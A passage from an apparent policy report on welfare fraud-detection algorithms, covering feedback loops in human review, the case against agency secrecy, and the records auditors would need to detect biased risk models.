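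Human review can also strengthen a loop. If a reviewer trusts the score too much and records 20 of the 350 correct claims as errors, the recorded hit rate rises from 30% to 34%. The model then looks better than it is, and its next version is trained on 20 false labels. Hiding the score from reviewers reduces this risk. The office should also avoid recording "no error" when a reviewer dismisses a flag without investigating, because nobody has established that the claim was correct.

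### Secrecy and disclosure

Agencies say that publishing their methods would help people evade detection. The Dutch government refused to reveal SyRI's risk model even to parliament, in case the details became public. Sweden's benefits agency gave a similar reason.

The argument for secrecy has some force for inputs that people can change easily. Someone who knew that a sharp rise in a bank balance triggered a check could spread the money over several accounts. Someone who knew an exact cut-off could keep a claim just below it. But people cannot change their age or place of birth to avoid a check, and these inputs often cause the most concern. Hit rates, the size of a random sample and the number of people flagged in each group would be of almost no use to a fraudster.

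Secrecy harms honest people, who cannot challenge a mistake they don't know about, and it lets agencies keep using bad models. Outsiders learned how Rotterdam's model treated mothers and migrants because the city disclosed the model. Agencies that disclosed nothing escaped similar criticism, which gives others a reason to disclose nothing unless the law makes all of them publish the same information.

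Agencies can publish results by group and the sources of their training data, and show the sensitive details to an independent auditor in confidence. GAO and TIGTA already work this way. Britain's IMA, however, cleared DWP's model partly on classified evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the IMA looked for the right problems. An auditor that sees secret material should therefore at least publish the tests it ran and its sample sizes.

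### The records an overseer would need

An overseer who wanted to know whether a system had a feedback loop would need:

- the selection probability of every case, including those the agency left alone;
- the reason for each selection, with the version of the model that produced any score;
- the results of the random cases, kept separate from the rest;
- the number of people in each group whom the agency scored, flagged, investigated and cleared;
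- every version of the model, with a list of the cases it learned from.

With these records, the overseer could make a comparison that nobody has made for Rotterdam, between the latest model and one refitted without the cases the model had selected. If the latest model ranked a group much higher than the refitted one did, and the random checks did not support the higher ranking, the feedback loop would be the likely cause. The overseer would also have to check that removing those cases had not left too little data on the group.

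Agencies often have no data on ethnicity or origin, but they don't have to collect it themselves. They could send their records to a national statistics office, which would add people's origin in a secure setting and return only totals, as the Dutch office did for student grants. If they also sent the office the reasons for selection and the results of the random checks, it could compare error rates between groups as well as how often the algorithm flagged each group.
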